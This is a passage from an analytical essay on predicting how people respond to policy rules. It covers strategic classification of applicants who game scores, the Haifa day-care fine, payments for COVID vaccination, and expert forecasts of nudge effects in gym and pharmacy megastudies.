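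The distinction matters for tax because a simulation could predict the total change in hours perfectly and still get the lost revenue wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose one person earns $200,000 a year, another earns $20,000, both work 40 hours a week, and each pays half of any extra income in tax. A reform cuts their combined hours by four a week. The government loses $10,000 a year if the high earner works the four hours less, but $1,000 if the low earner does.

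A past tax reform would be a better check. Researchers could switch the simulated workers from the old tax to the new one, then compare who changes their hours, and by how much, with tax records and surveys from the same years. Language models' training data probably includes accounts of the famous reforms, so an obscure one would be a fairer test.

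## Screening rules that applicants try to meet

The simulated workers who shifted income between tax periods changed the figure used to set their tax, but not how much they could earn. Applicants for a loan or a college place can do something similar. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils based on the number of books at home, parents can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

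### A threshold for perfect responders

Hardt and colleagues treat screening as a leader-follower game. The institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, who may then change their features, at a cost, before the institution applies it. The institution wants its decisions to match the applicants' original qualifications. Each applicant maximises a payoff of 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. A change is therefore worth making only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

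Suppose a lender uses a single credit score, and the people who will repay are those whose score was at least 600 before they tried to raise it. A loan is worth £2,000 to every applicant. Each extra point costs £20, paid to a firm that tidies up credit files, and makes nobody more likely to repay. Applicants will then buy up to 100 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, it accepts everyone who started at 500 or above. If it moves the threshold up by

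value of acceptance / cost per point = 2,000 / 20 = 100,

to 700, it accepts exactly the people who started at 600 or above (ignoring ties). Its decisions are then as good as if nobody had gamed the score. The good borrowers who started between 600 and 700 pay for this, at an average of £1,000 each if their scores are evenly spread.

The same idea works with many features if each combination of features has its own price, as an attic of 100 books does, and applicants pay only the difference from the price of what they already have. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm places past applicants on this single price scale, tries each possible threshold, and keeps the one that would make the fewest mistakes after gaming. They prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*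 (2026) shows that finding a locally optimal rule, roughly one that no small change would improve, is also hard in the worst case.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method did better than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated how spammers would change them.

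The lender's shift of 100 points works exactly only because every applicant pays the same price per point. If half the applicants could buy points at £10 each, they would raise their scores by 200 points, and no single threshold would separate the good borrowers from the bad.

### Applicants who misjudge the weights

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* points out that computer scientists took their perfectly informed maximiser from economics, where behavioural economists had already questioned it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) replaces this maximiser with an applicant who misjudges how much each feature counts.

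In their model, the institution computes a weighted sum of each applicant's features, with weights that sum to 1, and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Applicants respond as well as they can to the weights they perceive. To model these perceived weights, Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest a curve from the economist Drazen Prelec, which, like the one in prospect theory, makes large weights look smaller and small ones look larger. A moderately strong version of the curve turns true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into perceived weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

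Suppose a college weights an exam at 0.7 and an essay at 0.3, and accepts anyone whose total is at least 60. Two applicants both have a true total of 49. Each makes the change they think will bring them to 60 with the least effort, where effort grows with the square of the change.

| Applicant | Exam | Essay | True total | Total as the applicant sees it | True total after the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
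| Better at essays | 40 | 70 | 49 | 52 | 57.3 |
| Better at exams | 61 | 21 | 49 | 45 | 64.6 |

The essay writer stops too early, and the college rejects them. The exam taker gets in but works harder than necessary. A third applicant, with 40 in the exam and 90 in the essay, does nothing because they think their total is 60 when it is 55.

The college benefits from these mistakes if most of the people who fall short are unqualified, and loses if most of them are qualified. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove a general version of this (the printed proposition swaps the two conditions, but the proof is clear). In their simulations, shifting the average features of the qualified applicants was enough to turn the institution's loss into a gain. Even an institution that knew about the bias and chose its best rule could do worse than it would with applicants who responded perfectly.

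Applicants as a whole lose from their mistakes if the institution leaves its rule unchanged. If it adjusts the rule, qualified applicants can end up better off than if everyone had been rational. These results about who gains come from theory and simulated applicants.

### How 100 people spent ten hours

The user study tested only how people divide their effort when they can see the weights. In September 2024, Ebrahimi and colleagues recruited 100 Americans through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Participants had to advise a family member on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave each part of the application. Some participants saw only a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal.

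The first four hours on any part added 5 points each to its score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. With two very unequal parts, the best plan was 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the letter. With four parts, it was 8 hours on the interview, 2 on the résumé and letter, and none on LinkedIn.

| Parts and weights | Found a best split | Put all ten hours into one part | Other splits |
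|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With unequal weights, only 6 of 48 participants found the best split. On average, participants gave the most important part 2.1 hours too few when there were two parts and 4.1 hours too few when there were four. They gave LinkedIn 1.8 hours that they should have spent elsewhere.

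Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret this as misperceived weights, but a simpler habit of leaning towards an even split would explain it about as well. An even split would have given the most important part 3 hours too few with two parts and 5.5 too few with four, and LinkedIn 2.5 too many. All three averages are therefore between 70% and 75% of the way from the best split to an even one. Participants may have read the chart correctly but still wanted to put some time into every part, as Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggest. An even split was also among the best answers when the weights were similar, so the good results there don't show that participants had worked out the best split.

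The two explanations would lead to different remedies. A clearer chart should help people who misread the weights, but not those who dislike leaving any part of an application untouched.

The mistakes also affected scores less than their number suggests. Someone who split the hours 6 to 4 instead of 8 to 2 would have lost at most 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, because 8 to 2 is the best split only if the résumé counts between two and five times as much as the letter. Participants earned $16 an hour for a task of about five and a half minutes, so they had little reason to look for the last few points. People whose college place was at stake might try harder or pay for advice.

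*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) also checks the theory against the advice language models give applicants. The models recommended a more balanced spread of effort than a perfectly rational applicant would choose. This agrees with the user study, but it may only reflect advice that is common in the models' training data.

### Loss aversion and the lender's threshold

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, bring in prospect theory with a method they call Pro-SF. Each applicant starts with a reference point r, a rough idea of their present chance of acceptance, rounded to steps such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They judge a change in their features by

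U = π(p) · (1 − r)^α − κ · π(1 − p) · r^β − κ · b · c^β,

where p is the chance of acceptance after the change, c is its cost and b sets the scale of the costs. As before, π distorts probabilities and κ magnifies losses. An applicant with r near 0 expects a rejection, so acceptance feels like a gain. For one with r near 1, a rejection would feel like a loss.

Loss aversion alone, without the exponents or the distorted probabilities, lowers the best threshold in the lender's example from 700 to 644. With κ = 2.25, an applicant who expects a rejection sees the loan as a gain of £2,000 but feels each £20 spent as a loss of £45, so they will buy at most 44 points. A lender who kept the threshold at 700 would turn away good borrowers who started between 600 and 656, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence.

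But an applicant who was counting on the loan feels a rejection as a loss of £4,500. The two effects of loss aversion cancel, and the best threshold is 700 again. Lv and colleagues also allow for people who regard the cost as ordinary spending, which κ does not magnify. This gives four cases:

| Best threshold if the applicant... | Feels the cost as a loss | Treats the cost as ordinary spending |
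|---|---|---|
| Expects a rejection | 644 | 700 |
| Expects a loan | 700 | 825 |

So loss aversion can lower the best threshold, raise it or leave it unchanged. The lender can't work out which without knowing what applicants regard as a loss.

The lender may also face a mixture of applicants. Suppose that some are perfect responders, that the rest would raise their scores by only 44 points, and that equal numbers start at every score. Each point the lender takes off the 700 threshold admits a few bad borrowers from the first group and a few good ones from the second. If a bad loan loses five times what a good one earns, the lender should stay at 700 whenever more than one applicant in six is a perfect responder, so the cautious rule can be right even when the behavioural model describes most people accurately.

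Pro-SF handles many features at once. It predicts how each past applicant would have changed their features, then trains a classifier on the changed records. Lv and colleagues tested it on five real datasets, including credit card defaults and German loan applications, and one synthetic dataset of mobile payments. They compared it with the same kind of classifier trained assuming that applicants respond perfectly.

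| Simulated applicants | Pro-SF's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All biased | +9 to +13 |
| 80% biased, 20% perfect responders | +4 to +9 |
| All perfect responders | −3 to +1 |

The records came from people, but a program simulated every response, mostly using the same theory as Pro-SF. In one run, the simulated applicants had a κ between 1.80 and 2.25, while the classifier used 2.25. The gains therefore show how much it helps to know the right model, and that small errors in its parameters do little harm, but not that prospect theory describes real applicants. If people spread their effort evenly out of habit, for instance, this test would not reveal it.

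Lv and colleagues do report one test on human data, from a hiring task and a medical task that they credit to a 2025 version of Ebrahimi and colleagues' study. Pro-SF was right in 80% of the hiring cases and 78% of the medical ones, compared with 68% and 72% for the baseline, and it predicted people's changes more closely. This evidence is more relevant but hard to assess, because Lv and colleagues don't explain how they decided who deserved acceptance, and the accuracy figures depend on that. The 2024 version of the study contains only the college task, in which the researchers recorded how people spent their hours but not who was qualified.

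They also prove that a rule trained on predicted responses has an error rate at most 2D above the lowest possible, where D measures how far the predicted responses are from the real ones. If the two differ for 5% of applicants, the rule's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the lowest possible. The guarantee leaves out policy dependence, which limits its use against misspecification. The proof holds the real responses fixed while comparing rules, but in strategic classification applicants respond differently to different rules.

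### Gaming and improving

So far, the extra points have been worthless to the lender. But an applicant can also raise a credit score by paying off a debt, which may really make them safer to lend to. Likewise, a student can raise a grade by cheating or by studying.

Suppose that a share m of every extra point is real, and that applicants are willing to climb d points. The last person the lender accepts starts d points below the threshold and really improves by m · d. For that person to end up at a true 600, the threshold has to be

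600 + (1 − m) · d.

With pure gaming (m = 0), this gives a threshold of 700 for perfect responders and 644 for loss-averse applicants who expect a rejection. If half of each point gained reflects real improvement, the thresholds are 650 and 622. If all of it does, the best threshold is 600 for everyone, and the lender no longer needs a behavioural model to set it. The lender still needs the model to predict how many people will improve, because perfect responders will make the effort if they start at 500 or above, but loss-averse applicants will do so only if they start at 556 or above. Over-defence also does more harm in this case, because a threshold of 700 would discourage people who would have become good borrowers.

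A planner who can't predict responses well therefore has a good reason to prefer measures that are hard to fake. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who choose between improving and manipulating, and studies how far a rule's designer can steer that choice. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) adds that features can affect one another. For example, reading more may improve both a student's essays and their exam results, so a rule that counts only essays could still encourage useful work.

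We can't tell from the user study which kind of effort people prefer. Someone might spend ten hours improving a résumé by gaining experience or by rewording it.

### Does it help to publish the rule?

Institutions often keep scoring rules secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that rules leak and that outsiders can work them out from past decisions. Secrecy also doesn't stop people from responding to what they think the rule is. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports on a survey of over 1,400 job applicants who had taken a game-based skills test. Those who strongly suspected an algorithm was involved reported changing their behaviour the most.

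Such guesses can make even a perfect maximiser hard to predict. Suppose the lender's threshold is 700, but applicants think it is equally likely to be 640 or 700. A good borrower at 620 will raise their score to 640, because that costs £400 for an even chance of a £2,000 loan. Continuing to 700 would cost another £1,200 and gain only £1,000 more on average. The lender then rejects this borrower, and an analyst who saw only the features might conclude that the borrower was biased. A bad borrower at 595 also moves to 640 and wastes £900. If the lender announces that the threshold isn't 640, the good borrower moves to 700 and gets the loan, while the bad borrower stays at 595. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), study this kind of disclosure, where the institution tells the truth about its rule but may not reveal all of it. They assume that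 applicants share the same beliefs and maximise perfectly.

The best evidence from people comes from a field experiment in Kenya with 1,557 smartphone owners. For *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, as many Kenyan lenders' apps do. In the first part of the experiment, the app paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, for example by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call. Payment affected the number of texts they sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during the working day.

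The researchers used these responses to estimate a cost C for changing each behaviour. If a rule puts weights w on behaviours x, their model predicts that people will shift to x + w/C. They chose the weights that would predict best after this shift, so behaviours that were easy to fake usually counted for less. The estimated costs also reflect people who didn't notice the payment or didn't bother to respond, so the researchers didn't need a theory of bias. Costs also varied between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

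In the final part, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only that offer. Others also saw the full rule, with a calculator that showed what each behaviour would earn. The standard rule for high earners rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. On average, people who hadn't seen the rule made 5 fewer calls and sent 12 more texts, while those who had seen it made 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. Of these four changes, only the increase in calls was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level.

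Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of the standard rules by 17%, compared with 6% for the rules designed to anticipate gaming. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that an institution would lose less than 8% by switching from the best secret rule to the best public one. These results come from people's responses to real payments, so they are much stronger evidence than the simulated gains of Pro-SF. The main limitation is that phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and a lender with a more accurate rule might lose more by disclosing it.

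Publishing a rule seems to make the direction of people's responses easier to predict, which fits Lucas's view that evidence on behaviour is usable only when people understand the rule that applies to them. The size of the response is harder to predict. Everyone in the college study had a truthful chart of the weights, but most still missed the best split when the weights were unequal. A calculator like the one in Kenya might have helped them get closer, but no one has yet compared a published rule with and without a calculator.

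## Fines for parents who collect their children late

People who fully understand a rule may still respond to more than the amounts it sets. In 1998, six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, posted a notice of a 10-shekel fine for each child collected more than ten minutes after closing time. The fine was easy to understand, but late arrivals roughly doubled after it was introduced.

### The fine in Haifa

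*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private centres with about 34 children each. The centres closed at four, and if a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract did not mention what would happen to parents who were late.

Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks, then introduced the fine at six of them, chosen at random. They removed it twelve weeks later without explanation and counted late arrivals for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine. The fine was ten shekels, about $2.70, which the centres added to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels.

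The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published weekly counts.

| Weeks | Fine at the six centres | Six fined centres | Four control centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Not yet | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | 10 shekels | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | 10 shekels | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 | Removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Before the fine, parents were late for about one pick-up in twenty. Once they had adjusted to it, they were late for about one in nine, and removing the fine made almost no difference. The 10-shekel charge itself seems to have had little effect, so something else about introducing a fine must have changed the parents' behaviour.

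Chance in which centres got the fine is unlikely to explain the increase. Late arrivals rose more at every fined centre than at any control centre. If the fine had no effect, a random choice of six centres out of ten would produce that result only 1 time in 210.

### What the fine changed

Let v be what a parent gains from being late on a particular afternoon, and let m be the non-monetary drawbacks, such as guilt or fear of trouble. The net benefit of being late is v − m without a fine and v − m − f with a fine of f. A best responder is late when the net benefit is above zero, so a fine can only reduce lateness.

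The behavioural models used for airport guards have the same flaw. Under quantal response, the probability of being late falls as f rises, for any λ above zero. Under prospect theory, a fine is a loss, so it should deter parents even more. In all of these models, m stays the same when the fine is introduced. If m falls by more than f, lateness rises.

Several things could make m fall. In the table, K is the harm from a severe punishment, such as the centre excluding the child, and q is the probability the parent assigns to that punishment. R is the value of looking considerate, and R′ is its lower value while there is a fine.

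| Explanation | Value of being late before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine only adds a cost | v − m | v − m − f | v − m |
| A price replaces an obligation | v − m | v − f | v, if the obligation stays lost |
| Parents learn that lateness is not serious | v − qK | v − f | v |
| Being on time no longer shows goodwill | v − R | v − R′ − f | v − R |

The first explanation for a fall in m is that parents had seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they should not abuse the teacher's patience. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted. By this explanation, parents should have felt obliged again when the fine ended, but they didn't. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

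In Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation based on information, everyone is perfectly rational. They describe a game in which parents don't know whether the owner is strict enough to exclude a child or can only charge a fine, so parents limit their lateness to be safe. When the owner introduces a small fine, parents conclude that nothing worse will happen, and they still know this after the fine is removed. This explanation also fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks of the fine, when parents may have been testing how the centre would react.

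The explanation based on goodwill comes from a 2006 theory by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people do good deeds partly to show that they are good. A fine makes punctual parents look less considerate, because they may just be saving 10 shekels. If looking considerate was worth 24 shekels before the fine and 10 during it, the full cost of being late, including the fine, falls from 24 shekels to 20. This explanation fits the final weeks least well, because punctuality should have become a sign of goodwill again once the fine ended.

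Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that lateness may sustain itself. If another child is still waiting, one more late parent hardly adds to the teacher's burden, which could have kept lateness high after its original cause had gone. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, although the persistence of lateness seems to support the one about information.

### Why a small fine can fail where a large one works

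Suppose that parents at one centre have 20 occasions a week when they would gain something by being late, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 40 shekels. Suppose also that every parent feels an obligation to be on time worth 24 shekels, and that any fine, however small, removes it completely.

| Fine, in shekels | Late arrivals a week | Late arrivals if the obligation survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
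| 1 | 19.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 3 |
| 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

A fine reduces lateness only if it exceeds 24 shekels. An algorithm that starts with no fine and makes small changes, keeping only those that reduce lateness, would try 1 shekel and return to zero because lateness more than doubles. It would never reach 40 shekels, which ends lateness altogether.

A planner with records only from centres that charge between 20 and 30 shekels would make the opposite mistake. In those records, each extra shekel prevents half a late arrival. The planner would extend that trend back to a fine of zero and predict 20 late arrivals, but a centre that had never had a fine would get 8.

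The jump is easy to include in an optimisation once the planner knows about it. For fines up to 40 shekels, the number of late arrivals is

8 − f/2 + 12y,

where y is 1 if there is any fine and 0 if there isn't. This is the kind of 0–1 variable that the airport planners' mixed-integer programs already use. The difficulty is finding the 12, which takes data from centres with a fine and centres that have never had one. Abolishing an existing fine may not reveal it. If the obligation doesn't come back, lateness goes to 20, not 8. The parameters then depend on past policies as well as the current one, and a planner who tries a small fine everywhere may be unable to undo the damage.

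Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini provides some evidence for such a jump. Students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and some were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worst, even worse than those promised nothing extra.

The other half of the argument, that a large fine would have worked in Haifa, is an assumption, because Gneezy and Rustichini tested only one amount. They mention that many American day-care centres charge much larger fines, proportional to the delay, and seem to have few late parents, but this is based on casual observation.

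### Doubts about the study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein criticised the study in *Discussion of "Behavioral Economics"* (2006). In passages quoted by Econlib, he objected that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. These complaints are reasonable because the study depends entirely on simple counts.

In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Nick Brown also finds it suspicious that the number of children at each centre apparently never changed in 20 weeks. But the paper reports only one enrolment figure per centre, so children could have left or fallen ill during that time. Gelman says he has not looked into this study in detail.

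A 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* reports seven fined centres instead of six. The extra centre showed no effect, with an average of 6.25 late arrivals before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The published paper says it leaves out two centres because their records were incomplete, while the draft says this of only one. Leaving out the extra centre makes the effect look more uniform than it was, but the average still rises from 7.8 to 14.9 when that centre is included. Choosing the fined centres at random would produce a difference that large only 2 times in 330.

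*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) responds to Rubinstein's criticism. It covered ten centres for 18 weeks, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness again rose at the six fined centres, and it rose further after the fine ended, this time by a statistically significant amount. The study is useful support for the original finding, but it is a three-page draft by the same researchers.

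The second study also followed individual families, and those who were often late before the fine increased their lateness most. Chance alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since some of these families had probably just had a bad month. The result fits the explanation based on information, because families who were often late had the most reason to fear an unspecified punishment. But they may simply have had more afternoons when being late was useful.

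In an independent replication attempt, which readers discuss below Gelman's post, people on Mechanical Turk imagined the situation and said that a fine would make them late less often. This is weak evidence against the original result, because people may not foresee how a fine would change their sense of obligation to a teacher.

### Payments for vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers warned that paying people to get vaccinated could backfire in much the same way. People might take the payment as a sign that the vaccine was risky, or stop seeing vaccination as something they did for others.

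Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, tested this in Sweden on 8,286 people aged 18 to 49. They offered one randomly chosen group 200 kronor (about $24) to get a first dose within 30 days, and checked the results against official records. In the control group, 71.6% got vaccinated. The payment raised this rate by 4.2 percentage points (p = 0.005), and the effect lasted at least 50 days.

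The researchers also tried three nudges that didn't involve money, such as asking people to list four others who would benefit from their vaccination. Together, the nudges raised the vaccination rate by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Two of them had seemed more promising when the researchers asked people whether they intended to get vaccinated.

The payment worked, but it was more expensive than it sounds because most of the money went to people who would have got vaccinated anyway. Offering it to 1,000 people would cost about 152,000 kronor and produce 42 extra vaccinations within the 30 days, or about 3,600 kronor per extra vaccination. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that the payments are transfers to citizens, so society does not lose the whole sum.

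The trial shows only that the payment attracted more people than it put off. Paying people could also do harm later, when they decided about doses that nobody paid for. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) therefore followed up the same people in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. Those who had been offered money were no less likely to get an unpaid second dose. Surveys also found no significant effect on their sense of moral obligation, their trust in the providers or their belief that the vaccines were safe.

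Schneider and colleagues say they can reject even small harms, which they define as 0.2 standard deviations or more. That definition of small is generous, because the payment raised first doses by only about 0.09 standard deviations, and a harm twice that size could fall below the threshold. The result for second doses is much stronger than this standard requires, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.120. For third doses the interval starts at −0.097, so a later loss about as large as the original gain remains possible.

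Other trials had mixed results. In *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* (2023), cash raised verified vaccination in Ghanaian villages by 6.3 percentage points (the raw counts printed with that number give 5.1). Paying 20 cedis had a larger effect than paying 60. Perhaps the larger sum made people suspicious, which would fit the idea that people learn something from the size of an incentive.

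*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering all 41,548 adults in a German city. The trial found no direct effect of offering people money, but those who lived with someone who had been offered it were significantly less likely to get a booster than people in the control group. The Swedish comparison of individuals was not designed to detect harm to other members of the household.

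The review *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire* finds little evidence overall that payments undermine vaccination. Payments can also help people change much harder habits. In a trial described by the National Academies, 15% of employees offered $750 to quit smoking did so, compared with 5% of those who received only information. The National Academies also report less evidence that such changes last once the payments stop.

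### What to measure before setting a fine or payment

Obligation may matter less for vaccination than for lateness because most people also want the vaccine for themselves, and would still have a reason to go if a payment removed their sense of duty. A parent who is busy at four o'clock gains nothing from being on time, so only obligation, goodwill or fear makes them punctual. A planner should therefore find out how many of the people who now behave well would stop if those motives disappeared. A high rate of good behaviour is not enough to show this, since 95% of pick-ups in Haifa were on time before the fine.

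The planner would also benefit from knowing what parents expect to happen under the current rule. If they think their child could lose their place after a fifth late arrival, a small fine will reassure them that the penalty is milder. The planner could test this by announcing the same fine at different centres, but adding at only some of them that repeated lateness may still lead to exclusion. If lateness rises only at the centres without this warning, the cause is probably that parents learned the penalty was mild, rather than that they felt less obliged to be on time.

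The meaning of a payment can depend on where the money goes. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports experiments on preventing accidents in which fines and damages were the same amount. When the fines went to a good cause, people took less care than when they had to pay damages. A day-care centre could ask parents beforehand who they think receives the fine, and whether paying it would make up for the teacher's lost time.

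The planner could adapt Schneider and colleagues' survey questions about obligation, safety, trust and feeling coerced. They would describe the proposed incentive to a random half of the sample and compare that half's answers with the other's. For vaccination, it would also help to ask who is undecided, since *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* finds that payments had more effect on undecided people than on those who refused.

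Surveys are less reliable for choosing the amount. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would get vaccinated for various sums, and found no significant change in intentions below €3,250. The Swedish payment was less than a hundredth of that. The two groups were different, and a small survey can miss a small effect, but a planner relying on the German answers would probably have rejected a payment that worked in Sweden.

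A pilot is safer, provided it compares places with no incentive, a small incentive and a large incentive, and continues after the incentives end. It should cover only a few places at first, in case people's old sense of obligation does not return. Asking experts to forecast the results would be quicker and cheaper, if their forecasts were accurate enough.

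## Predicting which messages bring people back to the gym

Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested such forecasts on a large scale in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*. Thirty scientists from 15 American universities, working in small teams, designed four-week digital programmes to get people to exercise more. The researchers tested all the programmes at once on 61,293 members of a gym chain, and outside judges forecast how well each would work. Milkman and colleagues call this a megastudy, an experiment that compares many ideas on the same population, over the same period and by the same measure.

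### Fifty-three programmes and a control group

The members had all signed up for help building an exercise habit. The control group heard nothing more and went to the gym 1.48 times a week on average. Penn Today describes the simplest programme, in which members planned their workouts, received a text message half an hour before each one and earned points worth about 22 cents per visit. The other programmes varied the messages and rewards.

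Of the 53 programmes, 24 (45%) significantly increased visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered a bonus of 125 points, worth 9 cents, to members who came to their next planned workout after missing one. Its members made 0.40 more visits a week than the control group. They also made 16% more visits than members in the simplest programme (Shaywitz, 2022, *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*). That implies the simplest programme's planning, reminders and 22 cents added about 0.14 visits a week, and the bonus for coming back added about 0.26. Only about four of the programmes (8%) had a significant effect after the four weeks ended.

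The results are less informative about which programme to choose. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that the groups had about 1,000 members each, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.32 visits a week, but nearly all the effects lay between 0 and 0.4. Only 13 of the programmes differed significantly from any other, and the best differed from fewer than half of the others. Telling members that many Americans exercise and that the number is rising added 0.35 visits a week. The same message without the trend gave the worst result, slightly below the control group. Few psychologists would have a theory to explain that difference, and it may be due to chance.

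Payoffs alone would have predicted the ranking poorly. Under quantal response, paying more for a visit should always produce more visits. But a programme that paid $1.79 for each planned visit came 14th, and one that paid $1.08 came 51st, far behind the 9-cent bonus. Some of this variation is noise too. For a message about how many Americans exercise, the planner can't use the formula to make a prediction without first deciding how much utility the message adds, which is what the planner wanted to know.

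### What the judges expected

The forecasters were applied behavioural science practitioners, public health academics and lay people. All three groups greatly overestimated how well the messages would work. Shaywitz quotes the paper's finding that the forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic" and had "no robust correlations" with the results.

The first finding is solid, but Collins doubts the second. Each judge saw only three programmes, so each programme got about 17 forecasts from lay people, 9 from academics and 5 from practitioners, and no two average forecasts differed significantly. Noisy forecasts would correlate only weakly with noisy results even if the judges had some skill.

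Collins also calls many of the forecasts nonsense. For example, the judges expected more visits from a reward of 725 points, worth 52 cents, than from one of 300 points, worth $1.08. But members did visit more for the 725 points, perhaps because they also looked at the points. Collins tabulates nine programmes in two groups, one about rewards and one about what other people do. In each group, the pooled forecasts have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the results. Nine programmes are far too few to show that the judges had skill, but these correlations don't suggest that the forecasts were worthless.

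*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a later megastudy in which researchers sent 22 different text messages about flu vaccination to nearly 700,000 customers of Walmart's pharmacies. It was a fairer test of forecasters because this time they predicted the vaccination rate for every message. Collins reports that lay people's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results and got the average gain about right. The forecasts of the scientists who had designed the messages had no correlation with the results and underestimated the gain by about a quarter. Neither group picked out the best message, which told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

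Experts expected nine times the actual effect at the gym and too small an effect at the pharmacy, so a planner can't correct their forecasts by dividing them by a fixed number. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied a wider range of research, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive. Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, although expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. These findings favour averaging many forecasts over asking the most confident expert.

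### Published nudges and government nudges

Experts may expect too much of nudges because they learn about them from academic journals. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people free to choose. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States, and compared them with the nudge trials in two reviews of published research.

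| | Average increase in take-up | Relative to the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Trials by nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the types of nudges and their purposes.

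When journals favour significant results, published small trials tend to exaggerate the effects of nudges. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 points and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 4 points. The gain is significant only if the estimate exceeds 7.8 points. If journals print only significant gains, the published estimates will average about 9.5 points, nearly seven times the true effect, even if every researcher reports honestly. With a standard error of 0.5 points, most trials would find a significant gain, so this selection would inflate the published average only slightly.

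Most people who forecast the nudge units' results overestimated them, but DellaVigna and Linos found that nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated, perhaps because they see the failures as well as the successes. A planner who has run several trials and kept all the results may therefore predict the size of the next effect better than a professor who has read many papers.

### Models trained on people's choices

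A computer can also learn a behavioural model from a record of people's choices. Researchers have compared such models most thoroughly on choices between gambles, where classical formulas such as prospect theory give definite predictions.

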